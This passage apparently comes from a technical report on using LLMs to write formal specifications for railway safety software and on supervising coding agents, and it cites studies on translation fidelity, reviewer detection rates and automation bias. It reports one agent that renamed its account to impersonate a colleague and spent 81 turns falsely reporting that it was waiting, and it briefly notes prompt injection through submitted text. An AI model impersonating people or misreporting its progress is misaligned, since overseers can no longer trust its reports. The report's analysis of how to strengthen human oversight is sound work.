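The continuous formula needs six consecutive readings above 105, and this pattern never produces more than three, so the formula never requires the brake. The cumulative formula requires it from 0.6 seconds onwards. A prover would correctly accept the restarting timer under the continuous formula and correctly reject it under the cumulative one. Both formulas parse, and tools further down the chain receive only the formula, so they cannot be used to determine which one the engineers meant.

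Any program that satisfies the cumulative formula also satisfies the continuous one, because six consecutive readings are also six readings within the last second. A cautious team might therefore choose the cumulative formula. But neither formula states when the brake must stay off, so a program that brakes all the time satisfies both. Once the team adds that half of the requirement, the two interpretations conflict, because at 0.6 seconds on the trace above the cumulative one requires the brake and the continuous one forbids it.

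The cumulative formula also includes a time window that the sentence doesn't specify. Without one, brief excesses would add up over the whole journey, but the choice of "the last second" is arbitrary. A contract for this pattern should require the model to list such choices next to the formula. It should also allow the model to return several readings of an ambiguous sentence, because requiring exactly one formula would force it to guess.

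### How often translations are wrong

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems and asked GPT-4o to translate them into linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for behaviour over time. Only 49 formulas had the right meaning. The model found 98.5 per cent of the basic statements the formulas needed, but was much worse at combining them. One requirement allowed a navigation system some time to select its output after entering a mode, but the formula required the output immediately. In another, "unless" introduced events that end an obligation, but the model turned them into conditions for starting it. Ma and colleagues call these silent failures because the formulas are valid LTL.

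In Req2LTL, the model breaks the requirement down into a tree of scopes, relations and basic statements, and a fixed program converts the tree into a formula. With this strict output format, all the formulas were well formed, but only 88.4 per cent had the right meaning.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) reports a wider gap between form and meaning for a specially built translator evaluated on more than 200,000 requirements. For 86 per cent of its outputs, a tool confirmed that some behaviour could satisfy the formula, but only 28 per cent were equivalent to the reference translation. The 28 per cent figure may understate the translator's accuracy, because an ambiguous sentence can have more than one acceptable translation and the reference contains only one.

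Newer general-purpose models probably do better than GPT-4o, but the available tests are small. Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 15 requirements from industrial and university documents. Each model translated every requirement five times, producing 450 formulas for people to judge. They conclude that such models are becoming viable assistants for semi-automated work. Fifteen requirements, like FORGE's 15 runs, are too few for a safety argument, even if a model translates all of them correctly.

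Wang and colleagues tested the full process of checking C code against plain-language requirements. Their system, SpecVerify, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write assertions and the model checker ESBMC to verify them on nine Lockheed Martin control systems. Its verification accuracy was 46.5 per cent, comparable to that of NASA's toolchain, and it raised fewer false alarms. The accuracy figure covers the whole process, so it does not isolate translation errors. Wang and colleagues found that the language models occasionally misread requirements, and they still consider human monitoring critical.

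### CLEARSY's rules for railway data

The most relevant industrial trial comes from CLEARSY, the French railway software company. It concerns the data that ETCS relies on, such as speed profiles and the positions of balises, the transponders between the rails that send information to passing trains. As on the Cambrian line, correct software does not help if this data is wrong. In 2019 a French high-speed train under ETCS ran at 165 km/h through a set of points with a limit of 100 km/h. The national investigators then recommended using verification, testing and formal-proof tools when assessing such data.

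*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes CLEARSY's research project, ValidAItion, as it stood in July 2026. Claude reads clauses of the ETCS specifications and drafts rules in the mathematical language of B, which consists of set theory, logic and arithmetic. An established tool, the CLEARSY Data Solver, then checks track data against each rule and returns a verdict with counterexamples. One rule requires two balises of the same group on the same track segment to be at least 5 metres apart.

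Even this short rule can be mistranslated. The solver multiplies distances by 100, so the threshold has to be 500. A rule that kept the number 5 would parse, but it would accept balises 5 centimetres apart. Lecomte and Germain report that early drafts of the distance rules used unscaled values or wrong data types until the team corrected them.

The team states the project's coverage explicitly, which is unusual. The catalogue holds 147 rules from four parts of the ETCS specification. The pipeline can check 43 of them from its model of the track. The other 104 depend on things outside that model, such as the onboard computer's behaviour, operating procedures and the bit-level encoding of messages. The team has formalised 22 of the 43 and written another 60 engineering and consistency rules that do not correspond to a clause in the specification, making 82 in total.

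In the main trial, the team ran 42 rules on a dataset with planted errors, which took about five minutes. The run returned 28 passes, 7 violations and 7 results of "none", meaning the dataset contained nothing the rule applied to. Every violation matched a planted error. A separate run of three rules on a more realistic database found no violations. The team had yet to run the full set of 82 rules on three such databases.

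The seven violations are the most useful result because each shows that a rule can detect at least one real breach. The 28 passes are weaker evidence for the translation, because an overly lenient rule would also produce a pass. The seven "none" results provide no evidence of whether the translation is faithful, and Lecomte and Germain rightly report them separately from the passes. The run therefore leaves 35 of the 42 rules without evidence that they can reject anything.

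Claude can access the simulator's database only through a restricted, logged set of tools. It can read tables, build test scenarios and propose changes, but it cannot write the authoritative rules or scenario files. The tools also include functions that a pure translator does not need, which update and delete entries and reset the database. These are acceptable for a demonstration database, but a production tool set would probably have to exclude some of them.

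People also review eight kinds of artefact. CLEARSY already required an engineer other than the designer to review rules and input data, and the project extends this practice to model-written work.

| What people review | Who reviews it | A reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| The link from each specification clause to its rules | Signalling engineer and B reviewer | A clause has no rule, or someone misread it |
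| Draft rules | B reviewer | The rule is stricter or looser than the clause |
| Helper definitions and the functions that read the data | B reviewer | A position is relative to the wrong starting point |
| Auxiliary computations | B reviewer | A loop runs once too often |
| The origin of the simulator data | Signalling engineer | The data includes a customer's information |
| The converted data and its format description | Data-processing engineer | The converted data differs from the original |
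| Model-written test scenarios | Signalling engineer | The simulator refuses to load the scenario |
| Counterexamples, before anyone acts on them | B reviewer and signalling engineer | The rule is at fault, not the data |

The solver cannot replace these reviews. Reviewers and tools together caught several plausible but wrong drafts, including balise-distance rules that did not match their clause. Lecomte and Germain give most prominence to a different event, in which Claude wrote a test scenario that parsed correctly but that the simulator rejected because it lacked two required fingerprints, short codes computed from the data. This rejection does not show that the toolchain would catch a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning. Catching such a rule depends on the reviewers, and CLEARSY has not yet published how many artefacts they accepted, rejected or sent back, or how long the reviews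 took.

### Symbolic control from plain language

When an LLM's output goes to a synthesiser, the synthesiser can offer a very strong guarantee, but only for the problem it receives. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) tested such a chain with GPT-4o on the task of steering a simulated bicycle to a target without touching any obstacle. Symbolic control divides the possible positions and headings into a finite grid, works out which cells each steering command could lead to, and searches for commands that reach the target and avoid the obstacles. If the grid model covers everything the real system can do, the resulting controller is correct by construction.

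The model only turned a description of the environment into coordinates. If those coordinates are wrong, the controller is still correct by construction, but for a different map. One sample error in the experiment's prompts puts the upper edge of the area at 8 instead of 5, which could lead the synthesiser to plan a route beyond the real edge.

Bayat and colleagues described each of 20 environments in three ways, which gave 60 instructions, and compared three approaches:

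| Approach | Correct results out of 60 | Environments solved from at least one wording | Environments solved from all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model plans the route itself | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| The model translates, and the synthesiser plans | 34 | 14 | 9 |
| As above, with a second model checking the translation | 39 | 16 | 10 |

The same model improves from 7 to 34 when it only has to translate, which shows the value of the pattern. The results still depend on wording. As the last column shows, even with the checking model, all three wordings in a set led to a correct result in only half the environments, although they had the same meaning. The sentences listed explicit coordinates, so they were much less ambiguous than a typical safety requirement.

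The second model is not a checker as defined earlier. It blocked most of the wrong translations but let a few through. Bayat and colleagues limited the exchange between the two models to two rounds because, in longer exchanges, the translating model sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid to the second model. They acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantees.

### Annotations for C programs

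A high proof rate can also hide poor specifications. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) reports a test in which three models annotated 355 C programs in ACSL, the specification language of the Frama-C platform. An annotation can state, for example, what a function requires of its inputs and guarantees about its result. Each model had one attempt per program, without feedback. Frama-C then tried to prove that the programs satisfied their annotations.

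On average, Frama-C proved about 94 per cent of the proof obligations from DeepSeek-V3.2's annotations, 83 per cent from OLMo 3.1's and 82 per cent from GPT-5.2's. Each average covers between 132 and 177 runs, far fewer than the 355 programs. Of the two conventional generators used for comparison, one reached 99 per cent and the other 72, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which was which.

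These rates are weak evidence of fidelity. Beg and colleagues found that some annotations, especially those from the models, were trivially true or too weak to help show that a function works. A model that writes weaker annotations can therefore achieve a higher proof rate. The models also wrote their annotations from the C code, not from a separate requirement, so the annotations can copy an error in the code, as can the contracts that FORGE extracts.

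### Testing fidelity

Neither a parser nor a proof rate can show whether the model's translation has the right meaning, so a team needs separate tests. Each of the five main tests detects some kinds of error better than others.

**Vacuity checks** look for formulas that impose no constraint, like the empty statements in FORGE. A solver can also detect conditions that can never be true, which FORGE's audit would miss. The team can then test the formula on programs that are obviously wrong. A program that never brakes violates the braking formula, as it should. A program that always brakes should also violate it but doesn't, which shows that the formula omits the half of the requirement about keeping the brake off. A team can run these checks on every formula because they don't need an expert for each one. They cannot distinguish the continuous reading from the cumulative one, because both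 constrain the program.

**Back-translation** turns the formula back into plain language so that someone can compare it with the original sentence. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, used it on 285 claims from real safety cases. Gemini Pro reduced each claim to a subject, verb and object in a logical notation, then rebuilt a sentence from the notation. The rebuilt sentence matched the original directly for 101 claims and kept its meaning for another 148. For the other 36, or 13 per cent, part of the meaning was altered or lost. For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities" in one sentence, and "necessary to support safe operations" was left out of another.

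Part of that loss comes from the notation, which has little room for qualifications. But the 13 per cent counts only the losses that back-translation revealed, and Bloomfield explains how an error can go undetected. One entry, "Threat assessment by system architecture", had no verb, so the model had to supply one. If it had wrongly chosen "is adequate" instead of "is performed", the back-translation would also have contained "is adequate". The comparison mainly tests whether the back-translation is consistent with the formula. A reader who finds the back-translation plausible may not notice that the original never made that claim.

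Back-translation can also repeat an ambiguity in the requirement. The continuous formula translates naturally as "the train brakes if it exceeds the limit by more than 5 km/h for more than 0.5 seconds", which matches the requirement almost word for word. A careless back-translation of the cumulative formula would do the same. The team should therefore ask for wording that distinguishes the two formulas, such as "a single reading below the threshold restarts the half second".

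The model that translates the formula back must also not have seen the original text, because a model that has seen it can restore details that the formula has lost. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this safeguard for policies that AI agents have to follow, with the back-translation model receiving only the logical rule and a clause number.

**Distinguishing examples** let engineers choose between two candidate formulas by judging a specific behaviour instead of comparing sentences. A solver searches for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other. For the braking function, it could return the noisy trace above with the brake off at 0.6 seconds, which the continuous formula permits and the cumulative one forbids. An engineer who knows trains but not logic can say whether the brake should be on. A search for a trace that satisfies the cumulative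 formula but violates the continuous one finds nothing, so the cumulative formula is stricter.

Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* describes an assistant that lets designers choose between candidate specifications or answer plain-language questions, without showing them the model's raw output. Rakow, in *AI-Based Engineering*, suggests presenting the results of formal analysis to stakeholders as played-out scenarios and targeted questions. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) distinguishes two problems that such questions can help with. A formula may fail to match the sentence it translates, or the sentence may have several faithful translations. Improving the match does not solve the second problem, because someone still has to choose among the translations.

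The method works only if the right reading is among the candidates. If every candidate uses measured speed, no trace will show that the engineers meant worst-case speed. A team can get more candidates by asking the model for all the readings it can find. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) scores translators partly on whether they produce all admissible readings of an ambiguous requirement.

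**A second, independent translation** can supply more candidate formulas and reveal disagreements. Both translators need the same glossary, because a solver cannot compare formulas that use different names for the same signal. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness if the translators tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets 10 per cent of the requirements wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 per cent. If 8 of those 10 percentage points come from the same misreading, the translators will agree on a wrong formula for at least 8 per cent of the requirements.

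Repeated runs of one model are even less independent. Newcomb and Ochoa measure how consistently a model translates by comparing every pair among its five answers. If four are equivalent and one differs, six of the ten pairs agree, and the score is 0.6. A low score is a useful warning that a requirement is unclear or difficult. But a model that always assumes the continuous reading will score 1 even when that reading is wrong, so a high score doesn't prove that the translation is faithful.

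A translator that works on different principles from the model provides a better check. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a fixed grammar of English to derive the possible readings of a sentence, then tests whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to one of them. It certifies the formula if it finds a match, reports "not derivable" if a complete search finds none, and abstains if the result is unclear. The method handles first-order logic, which has no built-in operators for time, so it would need an extension for the braking requirement. Certification means only that the formula matches at least one reading the grammar allows, so if the grammar produced both readings of "for more than 0.5 seconds", *FOL-Proof* would certify either formula.

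**Expert review** is the only one of these tests that can draw on knowledge outside the sentence, such as how a speed sensor fails, but it is less reliable than many engineers assume. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether formal specifications would always make a team of robots win a simple game. Participants could answer that a specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that it allowed a defeat. On average, they were right 45 per cent of the time. Presenting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

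The participants were also biased towards approval. They judged valid specifications more accurately than those that allowed a defeat, which they got wrong more often than right. This bias matters because a reviewer's main task is to find the bad formulas. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but tended to be overconfident. Only 13 of the 62 participants were in that group, and judging every possible plan in a game is harder than comparing a short formula with its sentence. The results therefore can't be used as an error rate for railway reviewers, but they are a good reason to measure one. Siu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people trained in LTL were better at translating formulas into English than English into formulas, so reviewing a model's formula may be easier than writing one.

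A team can make the review more demanding by having the reviewer write down, before seeing the formula, what should happen on several speed traces, including a noisy one. A program then evaluates the formula on the same traces. The team can also slip in formulas it knows are wrong and record how many the reviewer finds.

The following table applies the five tests to four possible faults in the braking formula. The entries are reasoned estimates and not measurements.

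| Test | The condition can never be true | 50 km/h instead of 5 | Continuous instead of cumulative | Measured instead of worst-case speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity check | Detects | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Back-translation | Probably detects | Detects | Detects only with precise wording | Detects only if the wording names the type of speed |
| Distinguishing example | Detects with a sound second candidate | Detects if another candidate has 5 | Detects if both readings are candidates | Detects if a candidate uses worst-case speed |
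| Second translation | Probably detects | Probably detects | Detects only if the translators differ | Probably misses |
| Expert review | Probably detects | Probably detects | Depends on the examples used | Depends on knowledge of the sensor |

Automatic checks are strong on the left of the table and weak on the right. A sensible order is to run the vacuity checks on every formula, then use second translations to find requirements whose translations disagree, and then give the engineer distinguishing examples for those requirements. But formulas still need review when their translations agree, as the type of speed shows.

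### The assurance argument

The argument for this pattern is that conventional tools may rely on a model-written formula if six conditions hold. The requirement must be right, and every safety-relevant requirement must have a formula. Each formula must match the meaning of its requirement, and its signals must mean the same thing in the formula as in the product. The tools must be reliable, and they must use exactly the formula that someone confirmed.

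The front-end cannot establish that the requirement is right, but it can help engineers validate it. The original sentence does not make clear whether the excess is continuous or cumulative, and a formal translation forces someone to decide. The team should then correct the sentence as well as the formula. Otherwise, the next engineer who writes a test from the sentence may choose the other reading.

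*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* treats coverage and faithfulness as separate obligations. The distinction is useful in a safety case because a set of faithful formulas can still omit a requirement. CLEARSY's figures, 22 rules formalised out of 147, are a good model for reporting coverage. Even if the solver finds no problems, other methods have to check the remaining 125 rules, and the safety case has to list those methods.

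Faithfulness is the weakest premise, because small error rates add up over a project. Suppose a model translates 100 requirements with Req2LTL's 88.4 per cent accuracy, and reviewers find nine out of ten wrong formulas. About 12 formulas are wrong before review and about one afterwards. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 formulas are right after review is 31 per cent. For that chance to reach 95 per cent, reviewers could miss no more than about one wrong formula in 230. No study discussed here shows reviewers to be this accurate, so a team needs several different tests and evidence of how well they work together.

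The link from signals to the product is easy to overlook, because a formula can match the sentence and still use the wrong variable. CLEARSY's scaled distances are one example. On a train, "speed" in the formula might refer to a variable in metres per second. The glossary can prevent many of these errors if it gives data types and sources as well as units, but it has to be a controlled document, because one wrong entry can introduce an error into every formula that uses it.

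The premise that the tools are reliable has the best support, because they are conventional and some already have formal evidence. The CLEARSY Data Solver is certified as a T2 tool under EN 50128 for software up to SIL 4. However, the programs that convert the simulator's data for the solver are not certified, and Claude helped to write them. An error in these programs could cause the solver to miss bad data even if the rule it checks is correct.

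The signature rule described earlier ensures that the tools use the confirmed formula, as long as any change to the sentence, formula or glossary cancels the signature. Lecomte and Germain add two risks that a signature does not remove. Text that an engineer submits could contain instructions that mislead the model, and a later version of the model may translate less well. Reviewing every formula limits the harm from both if the reviewer stays careful after a long series of good translations.

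### Whether anyone has to read the formulas

Two projects in this reference appear to take opposite positions on human review. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* presents it as an advantage of FORGE that "the developer never has to read the formal models", while CLEARSY requires a person to review every rule the LLM writes.

One practical reason for FORGE's design is that formal methods are hard to learn and few software engineers are trained in them. Its designers also considered having the LLM write the formal model and generating code from it, which would be a specification front-end, but decided against it. Public Java code runs to hundreds of millions of files, while the formal notation FORGE uses appears in a few hundred at most, so an LLM has seen far more Java. A program that generates the final code from a formal model would also need qualification. In FORGE, the developer can read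 the Java that goes into the product, and the formal models only provide evidence about it.

That argument is sound for the models that FORGE extracts from code, because they are intermediate products of a fixed translator. A team can validate the translator once, much as it would a compiler, instead of reading every output. FORGE's translator still lacks that validation, so assurance engineers still have to review the formal models, even though developers do not.

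The argument does not apply to a formula that states a requirement, because an LLM produces the formula, leaving no fixed translator to validate, and no downstream tool checks its meaning. Unless a person judges that meaning, the continuous formula can reach the train without anyone having decided that a noisy sensor may keep the brake off. CLEARSY's rule is right for such formulas, although the company has not yet shown how many errors its reviewers find.

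The results of Siu and colleagues suggest that a signature from someone who has only read the formula is not enough. The signer need not be fluent in temporal logic. A conventional tool can work out what the formula requires on a dozen speed traces, and a signalling engineer can judge those traces while a specialist in the notation checks the formula itself. Similarly, at CLEARSY a B reviewer and a signalling engineer together check the link between clauses and rules. In the early experiments that Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025) describe in *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, an author with formal-methods expertise checked every model-written annotation. They plan to keep people in the process but focus them on manageable units. For the braking function, such a unit could be one sentence with its formula, its glossary entries and the traces the engineer used to decide.

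## Human-on-the-loop: the model acts and a person supervises

An agent's changes take effect immediately under human-on-the-loop supervision, whereas an engineer can sign off on a formula before any tool uses it. The pattern suits long, repetitive work that would take a person days to approve step by step, but its safety depends on the supervisor's attention.

Suppose the train's software has one signal for the measured speed and another for the worst-case speed, which allows for measurement error. An engineer asks an agent to rename the worst-case signal in 40 modules, rerun the tests and update the links between requirements and code. In the braking module, the agent mistakenly replaces the worst-case signal with the measured one. The tests simulate a perfect sensor, so both signals always have the same value and every test passes. But on a real train the sensor may read several km/h too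 low, and the brake could then stay off when it is needed.

### How a supervised run works

Supervision starts before the agent does anything. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of 19 experienced developers who use coding agents, builds on Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers begin oversight while configuring the agent and planning its work. For the renaming task, the main decision at this stage is which steps the agent may take without approval.

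Of the fifty published agent loops that Macedo surveyed, 36 per cent included human approval, usually before actions that were destructive, financial or external, or that affected live systems. Seventy per cent relied mainly on automatic checks such as assertions and rule checkers, and only one loop relied mainly on a person. The survey covers written specifications from a single public catalogue, so it shows how people intend agents to run but not how many errors the approvers catch. Macedo also cites research in which users trusted plausible plans too readily, and recommends requiring approval at the irreversible step.

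For the renaming task, that principle might lead to these rules:

| Step | Approval first? | What triggers an alert | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a module in the working copy | No | An edit outside the 40 listed modules | Restore the saved copy |
| Run the tests | No | A failure, or a change in the number of tests | Discard the result |
| Update links to requirements | No | A requirement without any linked code | Restore the saved database |
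| Change a test | Yes | Any attempt without approval | Restore the test and rerun it |
| Merge into the approved version | Yes | Any attempt without approval | Revert, then recheck all later work |
| Load the software onto a train | Yes | Any attempt without approval | No full undo once the train has run |

None of these alerts would reveal the wrong speed signal, because the agent edited a permitted file and the tests passed. A better alert would use the fact that renaming a signal should not change what the program does. A build tool can compile the old and new versions and alert the supervisor if the machine code differs in anything but stored names. Such an alert is effectively a checker, so a team that can write one should require changes to pass it instead of relying on a supervisor to notice a problem.

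Many tasks have no such property, so alerts have to come from weaker signs, such as an exhausted budget, several steps without progress, or a warning from a model. In the real coding sessions collected in *SWE-chat* (2026), agents rarely signalled uncertainty, although they wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code in 41 per cent of those sessions.

A separate reviewing model is a better source of alerts. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested such reviewers on code changes with known bugs. The best one identified 71.9 per cent of the bugs in open-source projects within its top five comments, compared with 47.7 per cent for a model released five months earlier. Performance fell sharply on one company's private code, where recognising a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. Railway software is probably more like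 the private code.

To stop a run, the supervisor has to end any commands in progress and withdraw the agent's access, but keep its files for inspection. Undoing the work can be harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a released run in which an agent in a simulated company needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back.

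Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. So if the agent's plan for the renaming task confuses the two speed signals, the supervisor has to correct the plan as well as restore the files.

Wang and colleagues also found that in 72 per cent of the failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. The typical error entered about a fifth of the way through the run and became visible much later, so a supervisor who waits for obvious trouble will usually be too late. Because the agents were general-purpose and the sample contained only failures, the results can help a team decide where to look for errors but can't be used to estimate a failure rate for a safety toolchain.

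### A check that developers can start themselves

A supervisor who sees only what the agent reports depends on the agent's choice of checks. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant that avoids this dependence. The assistant, which Amazon Web Services built with the automotive supplier AUMOVIO, has three tools: generate, edit and verify. The agent can call all three, but developers can also run verify themselves, at any time and on any code. The team reasons that a check the agent can skip is unreliable, and that the model that wrote a piece of code is poorly placed to judge whether that code needs checking.

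The checker searches the text of a function for patterns based on automotive coding rules. It cannot follow data from one function to another, so it would miss the swapped speed signal. Its scores can also mislead. Production code by AUMOVIO's engineers had 2.45 coding-rule violations per C function, compared with 1.22 for the best model configuration. Zinovyeva and colleagues explain that the engineers often omit a check when another part of the program already guarantees the condition, whereas the model adds checks everywhere. A supervisor who used this score to direct their review would spend more time on the engineers' code than on the model's, without any evidence that the engineers' code was less safe.

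Nine developers used the assistant on real projects for two weeks. Verify received four votes as the most-used tool and the other two received three each, too small a difference to mean much. More informatively, developers also ran verify on their own existing code, and only one of the nine thought the assistant's output always followed the rules. Because the pilot relied on a survey and did not count how many errors developers caught or missed, it does not show whether supervision works, but it is good evidence that engineers want a check under their own control.

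### How many errors escape

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent produces 1,000 artefacts, of which 20 are wrong, and that there is no later check after the supervisor's review. If the supervisor reviews a random 10 per cent and catches 70 per cent of the errors in them, the expected number caught is 20 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 1.4, so about 18.6 escape. If alerts instead flag 80 per cent of the wrong artefacts and the supervisor reviews every alert, the expected number caught is 20 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 11.2, so about 8.8 escape.

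More generally, if the model produces W wrong artefacts, and the supervisor reviews a share r of them and catches a share d of those reviewed, then W(1 − rd) wrong artefacts go undetected.

| Arrangement | Share of wrong artefacts reviewed (r) | Escapes at d = 70% | Escapes at d = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% sample | 0.10 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| Alerts only | 0.80 | 8.8 | 13.6 |
| Alerts plus a 10% sample of the rest | 0.82 | 8.5 | 13.4 |
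| Review of everything | 1.00 | 6.0 | 12.0 |

Because r and d are multiplied, better alerts cannot make up for a supervisor who misses errors. Even a supervisor who reviewed everything would have to catch 95 per cent of the errors to let only one of the 20 through.

A small sample is also weak evidence that a batch is good. If the batch contained 20 wrong artefacts, the supervisor in the first example would miss all of them about 23 per cent of the time. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate how large a sample needs to be. They assume that a document is as likely to be reliable as not, that an unreliable one contains two false claims, and that reviewers never miss a false claim they check. To be 80 per cent sure that a document is reliable, a reviewer has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, and find none of them false. If a supervisor reviews the same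 number of changes every day, finding no errors is therefore weaker evidence as the agent's output grows.

The escape figures leave out the effect of false alerts. If the alerts also flag 5 per cent of the 980 correct artefacts, the supervisor receives 16 true alerts and 49 false ones. If they flag 20 per cent, there are 196 false alerts, and only about one alert in 13 is true. A supervisor who has dismissed twelve alerts in a row may not examine the thirteenth closely, which lowers d.

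Adding a 10 per cent sample of the unflagged artefacts catches only about 0.3 more errors per batch. The sample is mainly useful for estimating, over many batches, what the alerts miss. More ordinary review can catch more errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in US food assistance payments. When the AI flagged only 60 per cent of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 did when they added ordinary review.

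### What supervisors detect

The escape figures depend heavily on the assumed detection rate of 70 per cent. The following studies give reasons to doubt that supervisors reach that rate, although none took place in safety engineering.

People tend to rely too much on automated aids, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises research that distinguishes two resulting errors, following wrong advice (commission) and overlooking a problem that the aid did not flag (omission). A supervisor of the renaming task could easily make an error of omission, because nothing draws attention to the braking module.

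Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested a situation close to this pattern. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent that edited the file directly. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed them despite a hidden defect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 usable cases (39 per cent). In 79 per cent of the cases where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

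In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the supplied checks, but many of their checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code for a customer's bill ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge looks thorough but passes, whereas a test with a charge followed by an equal refund exposes the error. In the renaming task, only a test in which the measured and worst-case speeds differ would reveal the mistake. Participants obtained evidence of the defect in 35 cases by testing for risks specific to the task, but they misread that evidence in five of them.

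Participants improved from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their first results. Programming skill also helped. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects, and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Right after a visible failure, participants fixed the next hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases, but if one correct task came in between, they did so in only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so this is only weak evidence that a single success can be enough for a supervisor to relax.

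Detection ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, so the average of 39 per cent depends strongly on which defects the researchers chose and cannot serve as an estimate for railway engineers. But it shows that the 40 per cent column in the escape table is realistic for some supervisors. At that rate, 13.6 errors get past the alerts instead of 8.8.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an AI-generated review affects experienced reviewers. They asked 29 developers, who had 11 years of programming experience on average, to review small programs with planted problems. Developers found a median of 50 per cent of the problems whether they worked alone or started from a review by GPT-4, and those who started from the review took no less time. GPT-4 had already reported 42 per cent of the problems on average, and the developers mostly concentrated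 on the lines it mentioned, so they added little.

In a third condition, the supplied review listed every planted problem, and the developers usually reported them all. An alert that names the fault may therefore be much more effective than one that only marks a file as risky. If supervisors caught 95 per cent of the flagged errors, escapes in the example would fall from 8.8 to 4.8. However, unflagged errors get less attention. The 50 per cent is not a detection rate for dangerous faults, because most of the planted problems made the code harder to maintain and did not make it behave wrongly. Current models also review code far better than GPT-4 did.

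A supervisor who knows less than the model may make the result worse. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and an artificial language. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent after they consulted it, but the model alone scored 75 per cent. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group did better when the model was wrong, though not overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. The models date from 2023 and the participants were not experts, but the result is a good reason to choose a supervisor who understands the system's design, such as why the train has two speed signals.

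How much review a team needs also depends on how well the alerts separate good work from bad. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patient records and state their confidence in each answer. A rule accepted the confident answers and sent the rest to a reviewer. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, the reviewer had to check 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's. The two models were almost equally accurate without review, but Sonnet's stated confidence was a better guide to its errors. A team that replaces its model may therefore need more review even if the new model is just as accurate.

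Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without testing any reviewers, that reviewers get 90 per cent of cases right, so no review rule can push reliability above 90 per cent. To reach even 85 per cent reliability, every system needed more than 90 per cent of its answers reviewed. Both reliability levels are far below what a braking function requires.

### The contract and the assurance argument

This pattern lets the agent act without approval on the assumption that the supervisor will notice a dangerous error, understand it, have time to respond, and act. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how this can fail when a person sees too little, lacks a practical way to check the work, arrives too late, or has no authority to stop it. The contract should contain at least one term to support each part of the assumption.

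| Premise | Contract clause | Possible terms for the renaming task |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor notices | Workload limit | At most 25 alerts a day; the agent pauses when five are waiting |
| The supervisor understands | Evidence shown | All changed lines, the checkers' own reports and a list of untested requirements |
| The supervisor has time | Reversible steps, time to intervene | The agent works only in a saved private copy; merging requires approval |
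| The supervisor acts | Authority | The supervisor can stop the run alone; a restart needs the module owner's consent |

If each of the four premises holds 90% of the time when the ones before it hold, the supervisor stops only about two-thirds of dangerous errors (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

Noticing defects takes time. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. These times include instructing the agent, so they are only a rough guide to review time. At 10.8 minutes each, reviewing 100 sampled artefacts would take 18 hours and reviewing 65 alerts nearly 12. Limiting how many alerts can await review makes the agent slow down when the supervisor falls behind, instead of forcing the supervisor to hurry.

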